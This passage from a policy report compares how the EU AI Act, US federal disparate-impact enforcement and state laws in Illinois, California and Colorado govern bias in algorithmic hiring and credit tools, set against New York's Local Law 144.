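The EU's AI Act addresses several of Local Law 144's weaknesses, at least on paper. It defines its scope by listing high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, rather than by how much weight an employer gives to a score. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public authorities can demand the documents, and companies that break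 these duties face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties don't apply yet because the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of hiring and credit systems will assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The Act requires overseers to be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, but the experiments on explanations and the Polish case suggest that awareness alone will not be enough.

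The Act doesn't say which fairness measure a provider must use. Technical standards are supposed to provide part of the answer, and Europe's standards bodies have drafted one on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the European Commission accepts a standard under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The choice of measures in prEN 18283 could therefore matter as much as New York's choice of the impact ratio. If the standard left the choice to providers, each could pick the measure on which its own system looks best.

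### The American rules

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination, and since 1991 its text has expressly covered disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

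An order or memo can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they have lost an investigator that could demand an employer's records, and without those records a single applicant can rarely show how a tool treats a whole group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine and argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. That is a better test than the one New York's auditors must apply, because an employer could select groups at equal rates and still reject people for reasons unrelated to the work.

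The federal retreat also weakens Local Law 144. The law's supporters expected published ratios to give the EEOC evidence it could act on. An employer that publishes a low ratio now has less to fear from the federal government, though it could still face private lawsuits and action by state agencies.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. California's employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A careful test can therefore help an employer in court, an incentive that New York's law does not provide.

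Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026). On 24 April 2026, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to suspend the proceedings because the legislature might replace or amend the law before it took effect on 30 June. Three days later the judge agreed and barred enforcement until he had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.
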